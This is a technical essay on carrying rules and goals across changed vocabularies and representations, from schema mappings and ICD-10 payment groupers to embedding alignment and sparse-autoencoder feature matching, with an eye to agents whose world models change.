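When a matcher can't find an exact counterpart, it may still find a class with a weaker relation to the old one. How useful that is to the funder depends on the relation. For a class X in B, the possibilities are:

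| AcceptedPaper is | A paper in X | A paper outside X |
|---|---|---|
| equivalent to X | pay | don't pay |
| broader than X | pay | unknown |
| narrower than X | unknown | don't pay |
| disjoint from X | don't pay | unknown |
| overlapping with X | unknown | unknown |

A broader and a narrower class together can be enough to decide most cases, but an overlap is not enough to decide any, because it means only that some papers are in both classes.

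Overlaps dominate the industrial product catalogues in the OAEI's Beyond Equivalence track, where matchers scored poorly. The best matcher, MDMapper, averaged an F1 of 12.7% across five pairs of catalogues, with credit for near misses. Most of that average came from its 39.5% on ETIM and eClass, where 64% of the reference correspondences are equivalences. It scored between 2.9% and 9.1% on the other four pairs, including 5.6% on eClass and UNSPSC, where fewer than 1% of the reference correspondences are equivalences.

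The low scores may be partly due to the matchers' design, since most look mainly for equivalences. But even a perfect list of overlaps would not be enough to translate a rule, because someone would still have to decide whether the rule applies to each product.

### What must be true after a translation

Database researchers have a precise account of what an incomplete translation guarantees. Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2005), in *Data Exchange*, consider an organisation that has a source database and wants to fill a target database with a different schema. It writes a schema mapping, which is a set of rules about what must hold in the target given what holds in the source. The funder's correspondence gives the rule

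AcceptedPaper(p) → ∃d [Paper(p) ∧ hasDecision(p, d) ∧ Acceptance(d)]

This means that every AcceptedPaper p in A must appear in B as a Paper with a link to some decision d, and that d must be an Acceptance. A has no records of individual decisions, so the rule can't specify which decision d is. The program that fills B creates a placeholder instead, which database researchers call a labelled null. If A contains two accepted papers, B receives these facts:

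| Paper | hasDecision | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, N₁) | N₁ |
| 2 | (2, N₂) | N₂ |

N₁ and N₂ stand for unknown decisions. Many complete databases satisfy the rule. In one, both acceptances are final, in another both are conditional, and in others one is final and the other conditional.

Fagin and colleagues define a certain answer to a query as one that appears in the result on every target database the rules allow. Two queries on the example give quite different results:

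- **Which papers have an acceptance?** Papers 1 and 2 are both certain answers, because every permitted database links each of them to an Acceptance.
- **Which papers have a final acceptance?** There are no certain answers. For each paper, the rule permits a database in which its acceptance is conditional.

The empty result means only that the translation doesn't guarantee that either paper has a final acceptance. A program that interpreted it as "no" would withhold payment for papers that may deserve it.

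There are infinitely many permitted databases, but Fagin and colleagues show that checking one is often enough. A program builds it by applying the rules and creating a new placeholder wherever a value is missing. The result is a universal solution, meaning that every permitted database contains a copy of it with the placeholders replaced by values. If a query uses only "and", "or" and "there exists", the program can find exactly the certain answers by running the query on this database and discarding any answer that contains a placeholder.

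The shortcut fails for queries that contain "not". If someone asks for papers without a final acceptance, the universal solution returns both papers, although neither is a certain answer.

The funder's rule is also a problem because it requires counting. The schema mapping lists facts that B must contain but doesn't prohibit others, so B could also contain a third accepted paper that never appeared in A. We can only be certain that the funder owes at least 2. An engineer can assume that B contains nothing beyond what the mapping requires, which fixes the payment at 2. That assumption is sensible on the day of the move, but it stops being true when staff start entering new papers directly into B.

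Certain answers treat every possibility alike, whereas the probabilistic mappings of Dong and colleagues would assign each answer a probability.

### Translating back

Whether a translation loses information can depend on its direction. Moving AcceptedPapers from A to B and back loses nothing, because the return rule can pick out every Paper with an Acceptance. But suppose the conference sends B's records to A using two rules:

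- FinalAcceptance(p) → AcceptedPaper(p)
- ConditionalAcceptance(p) → AcceptedPaper(p)

If paper 1 has a final acceptance in B and paper 2 a conditional one, both become AcceptedPapers in A. Swapping the two acceptances produces the same records in A, so nobody can tell from A which state B was in. With 20 accepted papers, about a million states of B produce the same records in A.

*Inverting Schema Mappings* (Fagin, 2007) defines an inverse as a second mapping that, applied after the first, has the same effect as copying the source. A mapping can have an inverse only if no two different source databases allow exactly the same targets. The two rules above do not meet this condition, so no set of return rules can recover B.

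There are two partial remedies. Fagin also defines inverses that need to work only for a limited class of databases. If the conference never accepted papers conditionally, the rule "every AcceptedPaper has a final acceptance" would recover B correctly. The other remedy is a weaker kind of inverse, which Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2008) describe in *Quasi-inverses of Schema Mappings*. It recovers the source except for differences that the original mapping ignored. In the example, the return rule would be

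AcceptedPaper(p) → FinalAcceptance(p) ∨ ConditionalAcceptance(p)

This is true but leaves unspecified whether an acceptance is final. It helps a funder who pays for both kinds of acceptance but not one who pays only for final ones.

### Translating through several steps

Records often pass through more than one system. Suppose A contains the facts Wrote(Kim, 1) and Wrote(Kim, 2). An intermediate system copies them and gives each author an ID number. B then stores only the ID with each paper. Kim's ID is a placeholder because A didn't supply one, but both papers have the same placeholder, so one person certainly wrote both.

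An engineer might try to replace the two steps with a single rule from A to B:

Wrote(n, p) → ∃i Submitted(i, p)

This rule allows a different ID for each paper, so it is no longer certain that anyone wrote two. A fund that gives travel grants to people with two papers might then give none. The engineer could add a rule for authors with two papers and another for authors with three, but no finite list of such rules covers every number of papers.

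Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2005) prove this for a similar example, about students and courses, in *Composing Schema Mappings*. Their solution is to allow rules that contain an unknown function:

Wrote(n, p) → Submitted(f(n), p)

Here f(n) is author n's ID, whatever its value, so all of Kim's papers get the same ID. Rules of this kind have been shown to express any chain of ordinary schema mappings.

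Even an exact description of the chain of mappings can't restore information that one step has discarded. If an intermediate system merges final and conditional acceptances, for example, no later rule can separate them. An agent that changes its world model several times would therefore be wise to keep its original goal and the intermediate mappings, in case the latest translation is too coarse.

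### Hospital payments under new diagnosis codes

When a rule's vocabulary changes, someone can keep the rule working by rewriting it in the new terms, or a program can convert each new record to the old terms and run the old rule. The United States estimated the effects of both methods when its hospitals moved to a new list of medical codes.

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays hospitals for an inpatient stay according to the patient's payment group. A program called a grouper assigns the group from the coded diagnoses and procedures and the patient's sex and status on leaving the hospital. Until 2015 the codes came from the US version of the ninth International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9). The move to ICD-10 raised the number of codes from about 18,000 to about 141,000. The payment rule had to keep working after the change, much as the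 funder's rule has to keep working after the move from A to B.

Mills, Butler and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of the Transition to ICD-10 on Medicare Inpatient Hospital Payments*, estimated what would happen. They started with about 10.9 million hospital stays from 2009, all coded in ICD-9. No large set of ICD-10 records existed yet, so they made one by translating the old records. They then assigned payment groups in three ways:

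1. They ran the old grouper on the original records.
2. They ran a grouper rebuilt for ICD-10 on the translated records.
3. They mapped the translated records back to ICD-9 with a standard table and ran the old grouper on the result.

The differences from the original payments were:

| Method | Patients in a different group | Change in total payments |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt grouper | 1.68% | +0.05% |
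| Records mapped back, old grouper | 3.66% | −0.34% |

Total payments of $119 billion would rise by about $60 million with the rebuilt grouper and fall by about $400 million with the mapped records.

Mapping back could cause problems because ICD-10 sometimes divides conditions differently from ICD-9 instead of only adding detail. About 5% of the entries in the table therefore had more than one ICD-9 alternative. The table's makers chose the one most frequent among inpatients, even if another was closer in meaning, and that choice applied to every payment group. Analysts rebuilding the grouper could instead examine codes individually and decide differently for different groups.

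A table made for one purpose may also work poorly for another. Mills and colleagues used the same table with a different set of payment groups, which also grade the severity of a patient's illness. With these groups, 4.90% of patients changed group. Mills and colleagues attribute the increase to the mismatch in purpose, although the finer grading may have contributed.

### Writing the translation by hand

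To translate the old records, Mills and colleagues started from the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs), the government's official dictionary between the ICD-9 and ICD-10 code lists. Over 90% of the 2009 GEMs entries from ICD-10 to ICD-9 were only approximate, according to *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*. Mills and colleagues therefore wrote eight translation rules that took the whole record into account.

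Several of these rules handled what ontology researchers would call complex correspondences. For example, one ICD-10 code describes a severe pressure ulcer that extends across the back, buttock and hip. ICD-9 uses four codes for the same condition, three for the sites and one for the stage. Another rule used the diagnosis to interpret a procedure. ICD-9 has a single code for implanting a radioactive element, with 263 possible translations for different parts of the body. If the patient's main diagnosis concerned the prostate, the program chose the translation for the prostate.

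About 19% of code translations still ended in a random choice, usually because ICD-10 asks for a detail that ICD-9 never recorded, such as left or right side. The random choices couldn't affect payments, because the rebuilt grouper deliberately put patients who differed only in those details in the same group. For the funder, the same policy would mean paying for both conditional and final acceptances.

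This was a sensible way to preserve existing payments, but the translated records contained no real information beyond what ICD-9 could express. The test therefore measured whether the new rule agreed with the old one on old cases. It did not show what hospitals should receive for distinctions that only ICD-10 can make. Mills and colleagues worked for 3M Health Information Systems, which sells grouping software, so an independent estimate would have been useful.

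### Later checks, and two codes that became one

Later estimates were similarly small. Mills, Butler and colleagues, in *Estimating the Impact of the Transition to ICD-10*, used records from 2010 and a newer grouper, and found that payments would fall by 0.04%. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, repeated the exercise with about 10 million records from 2013. Its *Estimating the Impact of the Transition to ICD-10* (2015) again reports a net change of −0.04%, with 1.07% of patients changing group.

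The net change is small, but the changes for individual patients are larger. Moving 0.41% of patients to better-paid groups added 0.13% to total payments, and moving 0.66% to worse-paid groups removed 0.17%. Since the average payment was $10,678, hospitals received on average roughly $3,400 more for each patient who moved up and roughly $2,800 less for each who moved down. Medicare can tolerate errors that cancel out over ten million stays. An agent that picks the action with the highest translated utility could not rely on this cancellation, because it might repeatedly choose cases with errors in its favour.

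Some of the shifts were unavoidable because ICD-10 had dropped a distinction that the payment rule used. ICD-9 had separate codes for unspecified depressive disorder and unspecified major depression, and only major depression counted as a complication that could raise the payment. Both codes translate to the same ICD-10 code, F32.9.

CMS treated a merged code like the more common of the old ones. Out of every 1,000 records, about 50 had the depressive disorder code and 5 had the major depression code, so F32.9 doesn't count as a complication. This minimises the number of errors, but it still gives the wrong status to about 9% of patients with the code (5 in 55), all of whom would previously have had the major depression code.

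The quality of the translation also made a large difference to the estimates:

| Translation of the old records | Patients changing group |
|---|---|
| With all the special rules | 1.07% |
| Without the rules for procedures | 3.5% |
| Without the rules that turn one code into several | 4.5% |
| With only the ICD-9 to ICD-10 dictionary | 6.5% |

With only the dictionary, eight payment groups disappeared and 40 others lost or changed at least half their patients. An average of 6.5% would poorly describe the result for anyone who depended on one of those groups.

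CMS also describes a pilot study that separated translation errors from ordinary coding errors. Coders read the original medical records of 100 patients and coded each case in both systems. Twenty cases appeared to change payment group. In nine of these, the ICD-10 coder noticed something the ICD-9 coder missed, and in another nine the reverse happened. The other two changed because of a difference between the code lists. The sample is small, but it suggests that variation between coders could cause more changes than a careful translation does.

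All these estimates came before the switch in October 2015. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* covers the switch itself, using 3.4 billion diagnoses of insured people from 2010 to 2017. The broadest disease categories showed no large changes, though 11 of the 17 had small breaks in level or trend. This supports the view that broad categories stayed largely stable through the switch, but it doesn't test the effect on payments, which depend on much finer distinctions.

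### Patient definitions in a clinical vocabulary

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they define a group of patients by a list of codes. A study of appendicitis might include everyone whose record contains one of several ICD-9 codes. If a hospital converts its records to another vocabulary, someone has to convert the list as well.

Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues tested this in *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts* (2018), using nine published definitions of patient groups and the records of over 5 million patients at a New York hospital. They converted the records from ICD-9 and ICD-10 to SNOMED CT, a detailed clinical vocabulary, using mappings maintained by OHDSI, an international network for health data research. They converted each definition by hand and by several automatic methods, then checked which patients each version selected.

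Hripcsak and colleagues used two standards of correctness. One was the set of patients that the original ICD-9 list selected from the original ICD-9 records. The other also covered ICD-10 records, for which the original lists mostly had no codes. To build it, they searched the vocabularies broadly and decided, code by code, what each definition's creators had intended. For two of the definitions, they also added ICD-9 codes that the creators seemed to have missed.

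Four of the nine definitions could be translated by hand without errors. For appendicitis, one SNOMED CT concept and all the concepts below it were enough. For the other five definitions, wrongly included and wrongly omitted patients together came to at most 0.15% of the correct number on ICD-9 records, and at most 0.26% on ICD-9 and ICD-10 records combined. Keeping the original lists and ignoring ICD-10 would have caused errors of up to 2.2%.

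The automatic methods did worse. One took only the SNOMED CT concepts that the old codes mapped to directly. On ICD-9 records, its error was below 0.5% for eight definitions but almost 10% for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Another method also added every narrower concept, to catch the more detailed ICD-10 codes. For rheumatoid arthritis, its error was over 250%, or more than two and a half wrong patients for each correct one. The mapping had probably led to a broad concept that covers many other diseases.

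The ADHD error shows why a person had to intervene. The original definition included a general ICD-9 code for attention deficit disorder but excluded a more specific code beneath it, for the disorder without hyperactivity. Both codes map to the same SNOMED CT concept, so a list has to include both kinds of patient or neither. Hripcsak and colleagues left the concept out because hospitals can't bill for the general code and so should seldom use it. They based the decision on how common the cases were, as CMS did with depression.

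Their low error rates depend partly on their interpretation, since they wrote both the translations and the standard for ICD-10 records. Another team might have judged the original authors' intentions differently. The results also come from one hospital. But the comparison with the original ICD-9 queries gave equally small errors, and it doesn't depend on judgments about intent.

Other translations have been less successful. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* describes an attempt to replace each of 276 British code lists with a single SNOMED CT concept and its descendants. Reviewers found a suitable concept for 257 lists, and a program had suggested that concept in 59% of those cases. Only 29 of the new definitions selected exactly the same patients as the old ones, and 52.5% had an F1 above 0.9. Some definitions, such as "other" forms of haemolytic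 anaemia, couldn't be translated this way because they worked by exclusion. The meaning of "other" depends on which forms the vocabulary lists separately, so it can change even if nobody edits the definition.

The choice of target vocabulary matters too. *Lost in transformation* examines how 585 kidney-related ICD codes map to four other vocabularies. Phecodes, a set of broad disease groups for research, covered 95% of the codes but merged them into 87 groups, one of which contained 51 codes. The mapping to SNOMED CT covered only 35% of the codes but kept most of those separate. A researcher who picked the vocabulary with the best coverage would lose many of the original distinctions.

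Translation can also reveal mistakes in the old rule. Researchers studying severe complications of childbirth mapped their code lists from ICD-9 to ICD-10 and back. *Trends in Severe Maternal Morbidity in the US* reports that they added 83 codes to the existing ICD-10 list and dropped 16. They also corrected the original ICD-9 list, adding 23 codes and dropping 11.

A translation may also need rechecking after people have approved it. Dymshyts (2024) checked 599 patient definitions in OHDSI's library against later releases of its vocabularies and found that changes had affected 343 of them (57%). The releases had withdrawn 630 concepts from standard use. Changed mappings had also brought 2,665 source codes into the definitions and removed 854, although nobody had rewritten the definitions. An agent that kept revising its world model would likewise need to recheck its goal after each revision,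 even if the goal's wording stayed the same.

### Comparing rules by their decisions

The medical studies tested translated rules by running the old and new versions on the same patient data. This detects differences in common cases but can miss differences in rare cases that don't appear in the data. Vernie and Grabmair instead compared language models' versions of EU laws by searching for every combination of facts on which two versions disagree.

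Their method applies to the funder's rule. Suppose two engineers have each translated the rule into B's terms, and their versions use three facts about a paper: whether the conference accepted it (a), whether conditions are still outstanding (c), and whether the authors withdrew it (w).

- Version 1 pays if a is true and w is false.
- Version 2 pays if a is true and c is false.

Both versions look reasonable, and they agree on six of the eight combinations of facts. A SAT solver can find the other two by searching for cases in which exactly one version pays:

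| Accepted | Conditions outstanding | Withdrawn | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | pays | doesn't pay |
| yes | no | yes | doesn't pay | pays |

Each case lists only the facts needed to make the versions disagree. The paper's track and length don't appear, because the versions disagree regardless of them. A language model then turns each case into a short story for a legal expert, ending with a question that even someone who can't read the logic can answer. The funder might read, "The conference accepted a paper on condition that the authors shorten it, and they haven't done so yet. Do you pay?"

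The funder learns more from this than from a single score. Graus (2026), whom Vernie and Grabmair cite, compared language models' decision rules with one written by people and measured the share of input combinations on which they agreed. The two engineers' versions would score 75% on that measure, but the funder couldn't tell from the score that the disagreements concern conditions and withdrawals.

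The search covers only facts that both versions mention. If one version divides acceptance into four requirements and the other into two different ones, the comparison has to treat "accepted" as a single fact and ignore the requirements beneath it. Vernie and Grabmair measure how much of each pair the comparison covers and drop pairs with coverage below 40%, so more than half of the structure may be unexamined in the pairs they keep. They then group cases with the same underlying cause, choose the simplest from each group, and show experts at most 25 per law.

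The method doesn't need a known correct answer, which is useful because legal experts may disagree about what the law means. Without one, though, it can show where two versions differ but not which is right. It also misses any mistake that both versions share. If two engineers both matched AcceptedPaper to its false friend in ontology C, their rules would give the same result in every case, and the funder would still overpay.

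## Matching learned representations

A trained neural network has no list of classes for a matcher to read. It turns each input into vectors, which are long rows of numbers, and whatever concepts it uses are somewhere in those numbers. For about ten years, researchers have studied an intermediate case in which they convert the entities in two ordinary knowledge graphs into vectors and match the vectors.

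### From graphs to vectors

A knowledge graph embedding assigns a vector to every entity and relation. A translation-based embedding treats each relation as a step from one entity to another. Training adjusts the vectors so that h + r ≈ t for each fact (h, r, t), such as "Kim wrote Paper 1", by reducing the total of ‖h + r − t‖ over all facts. If Kim is at (2, 1) and "wrote" is the step (1, 2), Paper 1 should end up near (3, 3).

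Two graphs that train separately get unrelated coordinates. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Multilingual Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Cross-lingual Knowledge Alignment*, tied the two spaces together with seed correspondences. Their program, MTransE, learns a matrix M that takes entities from the first space to their known counterparts in the second. For each pair of facts already known to correspond, it tries to reduce

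‖Mh − h′‖ + ‖Mt − t′‖

To match any other entity e, it computes Me and picks the nearest entity in the second graph.

Suppose the seeds are Kim and Lee. Kim is at (2, 1) in the first space and (−1, 2) in the second, and Lee is at (0, 1) in the first and (−1, 0) in the second. The only linear map that fits both is a quarter turn, which takes (x, y) to (−y, x). It moves Paper 1 to (−3, 3). If the second graph has an unlabelled paper p at (−2.9, 3.1) and another at (−1, −2), MTransE matches Paper 1 with p.

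Two seeds were enough because the example has two dimensions. An unrestricted linear map between 75-dimensional spaces, the size Chen and colleagues used in their smaller test, needs at least 75 independent pairs. They had 16,470 pairs of aligned facts for English and French.

In that test, the right answer was among the ten nearest entities in 59% of cases from English to French and 66% from English to German. MTransE trains the embeddings and the map together. When Chen and colleagues trained each graph's embeddings separately and fitted a linear map afterwards, the figures fell to 12% and 22%. An agent's two world models would normally have to be matched in this harder way, since both would already be trained.

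The errors tend to be near misses. For "California", the three nearest French entries were San Francisco, Los Angeles and Santa Monica, and Californie came fourth. Nearest-neighbour search also returns a result for every entity, even when no counterpart exists.

### Entity alignment with fewer names and seeds

*A Benchmarking Study of Embedding-based Entity Alignment for Knowledge Graphs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 embedding methods on new test sets called OpenEA. Each method trained on 20% of the correct pairs. The table shows F1 on three of the sparser sets, each with 15,000 pairs. For the embedding methods (the top three rows), F1 equals the share of entities whose first-ranked match is correct.

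| Matcher | English–French | DBpedia–Wikidata | DBpedia–YAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTransE | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.463 |
| BootEA | 0.507 | 0.572 | 0.739 |
| RDGCN | 0.755 | 0.515 | 0.931 |
| PARIS | 0.903 | 0.734 | 0.884 |
| LogMap | 0.771 | – | 0.957 |

Older symbolic matchers score highest on all three sets, PARIS on the first two and LogMap on the third, and neither needs seeds. But both depend on names and other text. LogMap returned nothing for Wikidata, whose identifiers are numbers. When Sun and colleagues kept only the relations between entities in the English–French set, neither symbolic matcher returned any matches. RDGCN, which also uses text, fell from 0.755 to 0.255. BootEA stayed at 0.507 because it doesn't use text.

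The vectors also produced hubs, entities that are the nearest neighbour of many others, while a large share of entities were nobody's nearest neighbour. Stable matching, which also helped on the Anatomy track, raised MTransE's score on DBpedia–YAGO from 0.463 to 0.694 without changing the vectors.

Later results still favour methods that combine relations with readable data. FLORA (Peng, Bonald and Suchanek, 2025) extends PARIS to combinations of relations, such as a birth date together with a family name. It matched Lady Gaga in DBpedia with Q19848 in Wikidata from her date of birth and a song that features her. On DBpedia–Wikidata, its F1 is 0.893 without seeds and 0.908 with them, so seeds add little when there are dates and titles to compare. Peng and colleagues list PARIS at 0.824 on this set, while the earlier study reported 0.734, so small gaps between published scores shouldn't be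 given much weight. On a Chinese–English set, the best matcher that used only structure ranked the right entity first in 74% of cases, compared with 98% for FLORA.

Matchers that use only structure depend more on seeds. *Breaking the Reasoning Horizon in Entity Alignment Foundation Models* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can match new graphs without retraining. It locates each entity by the seeds within a few links of it. An entity with no seed that close starts out as a row of zeros, and having fewer seeds would leave more entities starting this way.

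Even the good scores are partly due to matching entities having the same name. Jang, Kim and Ko (2026) found in *HELEA* that 82% of the correct pairs in the DBpedia–Wikidata set have identical names, as do 99.9% in the DBpedia–YAGO set. They added pairs of different things with the same name, such as *Romeo and Juliet* the play and the ballet, and had matchers accept or reject each pair. On the DBpedia–Wikidata version, exact name matching had an F1 of 0.579, worse than the 0.662 for accepting every pair. BERT-INT, which had ranked the right entity first in 99% of cases on the original set, scored 0.688. Their own system, HELEA, which uses a language model to compare the facts around each entity, scored 0.967. So a matcher can distinguish different things with the same name if it can use those facts.

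The second version of OpenEA encodes the entity names in DBpedia and YAGO to remove this shortcut. *LightEA* (2022) reports that the better of two versions of its matcher scores from 0.51 to 0.98 on its 16 sets, depending on the graphs. Structure alone can therefore be enough for matching, but these tests still supply seeds and a finite list of entities.

### What a trained network leaves out

A network's internal vectors supply much less than a graph does:

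| A symbolic matcher receives | What a trained network has instead |
|---|---|
| A finite list of entities | A continuous space, with no list of which directions are concepts |
| Names | No labels on the internal vectors |
| Axioms | No statements that a reasoner could use |
| Known instances | Any input that both networks can process |
| Relations between entities | Distances between vectors |

The missing list of entities is the most serious gap, because nearly every method in the earlier sections begins by looping over such a list. The vectors' coordinates don't provide one. Wherever the network's next step is linear, an engineer could rotate all the vectors, undo the rotation in that step and get exactly the same outputs, but the third coordinate, for example, would then mean something different or nothing in particular.

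Logical repair can't be used on learned representations because they have no axioms. An engineer can observe that two patterns of activity never occur together on a set of inputs, but this is only a regularity in the data, and later inputs might break it, for example by including a paper with two decisions.

People can still feed the same decision letters to both networks and compare the responses, as in the earlier example of running two world models on the same observations. Researchers also fit maps between whole networks this way. People can also compare the distances between representations within each network, since a rotation doesn't change them.

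### Matching concepts by distance alone

ABSURDIST showed that distances can be enough to match artificial points. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, asked whether the same is true of real data. They built vectors for words using a large web corpus, for objects using their co-occurrence in photographs, and for sounds using their co-occurrence in recordings. Each set of vectors gave its own table of similarities between concepts.

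To score a proposed mapping, they put the two tables in the order it implies and computed the rank correlation between them. If "rabbit" is closer to "fox" than to "violin" in text, a good mapping should pair these words with images that have the same pattern. They then sampled up to 10,000 mappings at each level of accuracy and checked whether more accurate mappings scored higher. For text and images, the correlation between score and accuracy depended on the number of concepts:

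| Concepts | Possible mappings | Correlation of score with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 3.6 million | 0.16 |
| 30 | about 10³² | 0.67 |
| 100 | about 10¹⁵⁸ | 0.96 |
| 300 | about 10⁶¹⁴ | 0.98 |

With ten concepts, many wrong mappings score higher than the right one, though adding a third system helps a little. When Roads and Love added sound to text and images, the share of wrong mappings that scored below the right one rose from about 0.50 to 0.61.

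These results concern the score and leave open the separate problem of finding the best mapping. The test also included only concepts that both systems had, and people had labelled the objects in the photographs, so the data came with a finite inventory. A version built from image pixels still did fairly well.

Their figures on small errors are less encouraging for goals. Swapping two concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered the score by 1.31% on average, while swapping two from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered it by only 0.16%. A mapping that confused final with conditional acceptance could therefore have a nearly perfect score, and the funder would still pay the wrong amount.

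Researchers working on word translation have gone further and searched for the mapping itself. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) began with separate word vectors for two languages and no dictionary. They trained a rotation until a neural network could hardly tell the rotated vectors of one language from the vectors of the other. They then used the most reliable word pairs to fit the rotation more exactly.

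Unsupervised matching of word vectors works for similar languages but often fails for distant ones. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that the method translated about 82% of test words correctly from English to Spanish and almost none from English to Estonian or Finnish. Using identically spelled words as seeds raised accuracy for Estonian and Finnish to roughly 30%. The method also did much worse when the two sets of vectors were trained on different kinds of text or with different algorithms. Later methods work for more languages, but Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, still found complete failure on 87 of 210 language pairs.

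An agent's new world model may well be trained on different data with a different algorithm. This evidence suggests that a few seeds would help a lot and that distances alone are unlikely to determine the match.

### Looking for a list of concepts inside a network

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the missing inventory. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's vector v as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

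v ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a direction, and aᵢ is how strongly that direction is present. Training keeps nearly all of the aᵢ at zero for any given input, so only a few directions represent it. Researchers call the directions features and describe each one in words by looking at the inputs that activate it. One feature might respond to railway stations and another to polite refusals.

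If such a list were reliable, people could match features much as they match classes. One check is to train two autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random starting values, and compare their dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with Llama 3 8B, an open language model. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% appeared in both. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

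If a goal depends on three features, the chance that all three have counterparts is probably higher than the 2.7% implied by an independent 30% chance for each. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear carry most of the information the network needs for its predictions. The others mostly respond to rare details of spelling or wording, and removing any one of them has little effect.

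They also found that several unstable features together often cover a small region of the space that recurs between runs, though each run divides it differently, so these features are not simply noise. For example, one dictionary may describe a plane with two directions at right angles, and another may use the same pair turned by 45 degrees. Each direction in the second dictionary is then equally similar to both directions in the first, so there is no good one-to-one match, even though both dictionaries describe the same plane. A goal that refers to the whole plane could still be translated between them.

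The share of directions that match depends on what counts as a match. Most of these studies measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions. A threshold of 0.7 allows directions up to about 46 degrees apart, while 0.95 allows only about 18. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares dictionaries trained on different datasets for two text-embedding models. It counts a match only if neither direction has any other candidate, and finds that 25–57% of directions match. At most 15% match with principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

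Forcing every feature to have a partner can hide the lack of a good match, because the best available partner may still be a poor one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the Hungarian algorithm to match features twice, once by the directions that detect them and once by the directions that rebuild the vector. The two matchings can largely agree even when far fewer of the pairs are strongly similar.

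Agreement between dictionaries also doesn't prove that either is right. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) tests this on artificial data made from 256 known features. Across 200 training runs in ten settings, the autoencoders rebuilt the data almost as well as possible but recovered under 4% of the true features on average in every setting, at a threshold of 0.95. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 directions raised recovery from 0.1% to 3.6%. These percentages may not carry over to real dictionaries, which are far larger and trained differently, but the result shows that good reconstruction isn't evidence that a dictionary has found the true features.

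A more practical test is whether matched features have the same effect on the network's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) removes a feature found by one autoencoder, removes the matching feature found by another, and compares the effects. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11. It is an open question whether a feature that passes also keeps the same description.

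### Features that split

The size of the dictionary also affects which features it contains. A small dictionary might have one feature for acceptance, where a larger one has separate features for final and conditional acceptance. Researchers call this feature splitting. It resembles the difference in granularity between ontologies A and B, although here nobody chose the granularity to suit a purpose.

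*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes for networks that process chemical structures. In the early layers, the features hardly change with dictionary size. In other layers, most features have a similar feature in the other dictionary, but fewer have a one-to-one match, as one would expect if features split. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also finds many features with a match in every larger dictionary it tested. Some features are therefore stable across dictionary sizes, and a goal would be safer if it depended on those.

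A related fault, absorption, is harder to notice. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes it as general features being absorbed into specific ones. Suppose a larger dictionary has one feature that people label "acceptance" and another for conditional acceptance. With absorption, the general feature can stay inactive whenever the specific one is active. The label still looks right, but a funder who paid each time "acceptance" was active would not pay for any conditional acceptance.

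Merging could cause the opposite error. If a small dictionary had one feature for two things that usually occur together, such as accepted papers and presented papers, no matching rule could separate them. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* cites evidence that correlated features distort narrow dictionaries, though *A Dominant Diffuse Phase* looked for merged features in its artificial data and found none.

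### Which symbolic methods could return

With a usable list of features, several of the earlier methods would work again. If both networks read the same 100 decision letters, a matcher could compute the Jaccard coefficient between any two features. Suppose the old "acceptance" feature is active on 30 letters, one new feature is active on only 20 of these, and another is active on only the other 10. Alone, the new features score 0.67 and 0.33, so neither is a good match, but "either of the two" scores 1. This is a complex correspondence, and the matcher would have to test combinations of features to find it.

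Cosines can compare the directions of two features only when both are in the same vector space. Two different networks have different spaces, so comparing their features requires shared inputs, a map between the spaces, or a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both networks at once.

Matching features by their descriptions could also bring back a problem with matching by name, which is that the same word can refer to different concepts. A person or language model writes each description after seeing examples, so two features labelled "acceptance" may differ on cases outside those examples.

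Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, show how well features can work when both sides do share a dictionary. Their method, SAE-IDF, has one language model read each entity in context and records which features are active. It then weights each feature by its rarity:

weight = log [N / (1 + number of entities that activate it)]

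Here N is the number of entities, and negative weights become 0. Among 1,000 entities, a feature active on nine gets a weight of 4.6, one active on 499 gets 0.7, and one active on all of them gets nothing. SAE-IDF ranks candidates by the cosine of the weighted lists. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks with the model Gemma-2-9B:

| Task | Text comparison | Raw vectors | Features, unweighted | SAE-IDF |
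|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.734 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.886 |
| Chinese to English conference terms | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath (formal mathematics) | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 |

The unweighted features do worse than the raw vectors, so most of the gain comes from ignoring features that nearly everything activates. People can also see which features produced a match. For a class called "trainstation", two features about railways and stations account for 93% of the similarity to RailwayStation. A class for car engines ranks first with the raw vectors.

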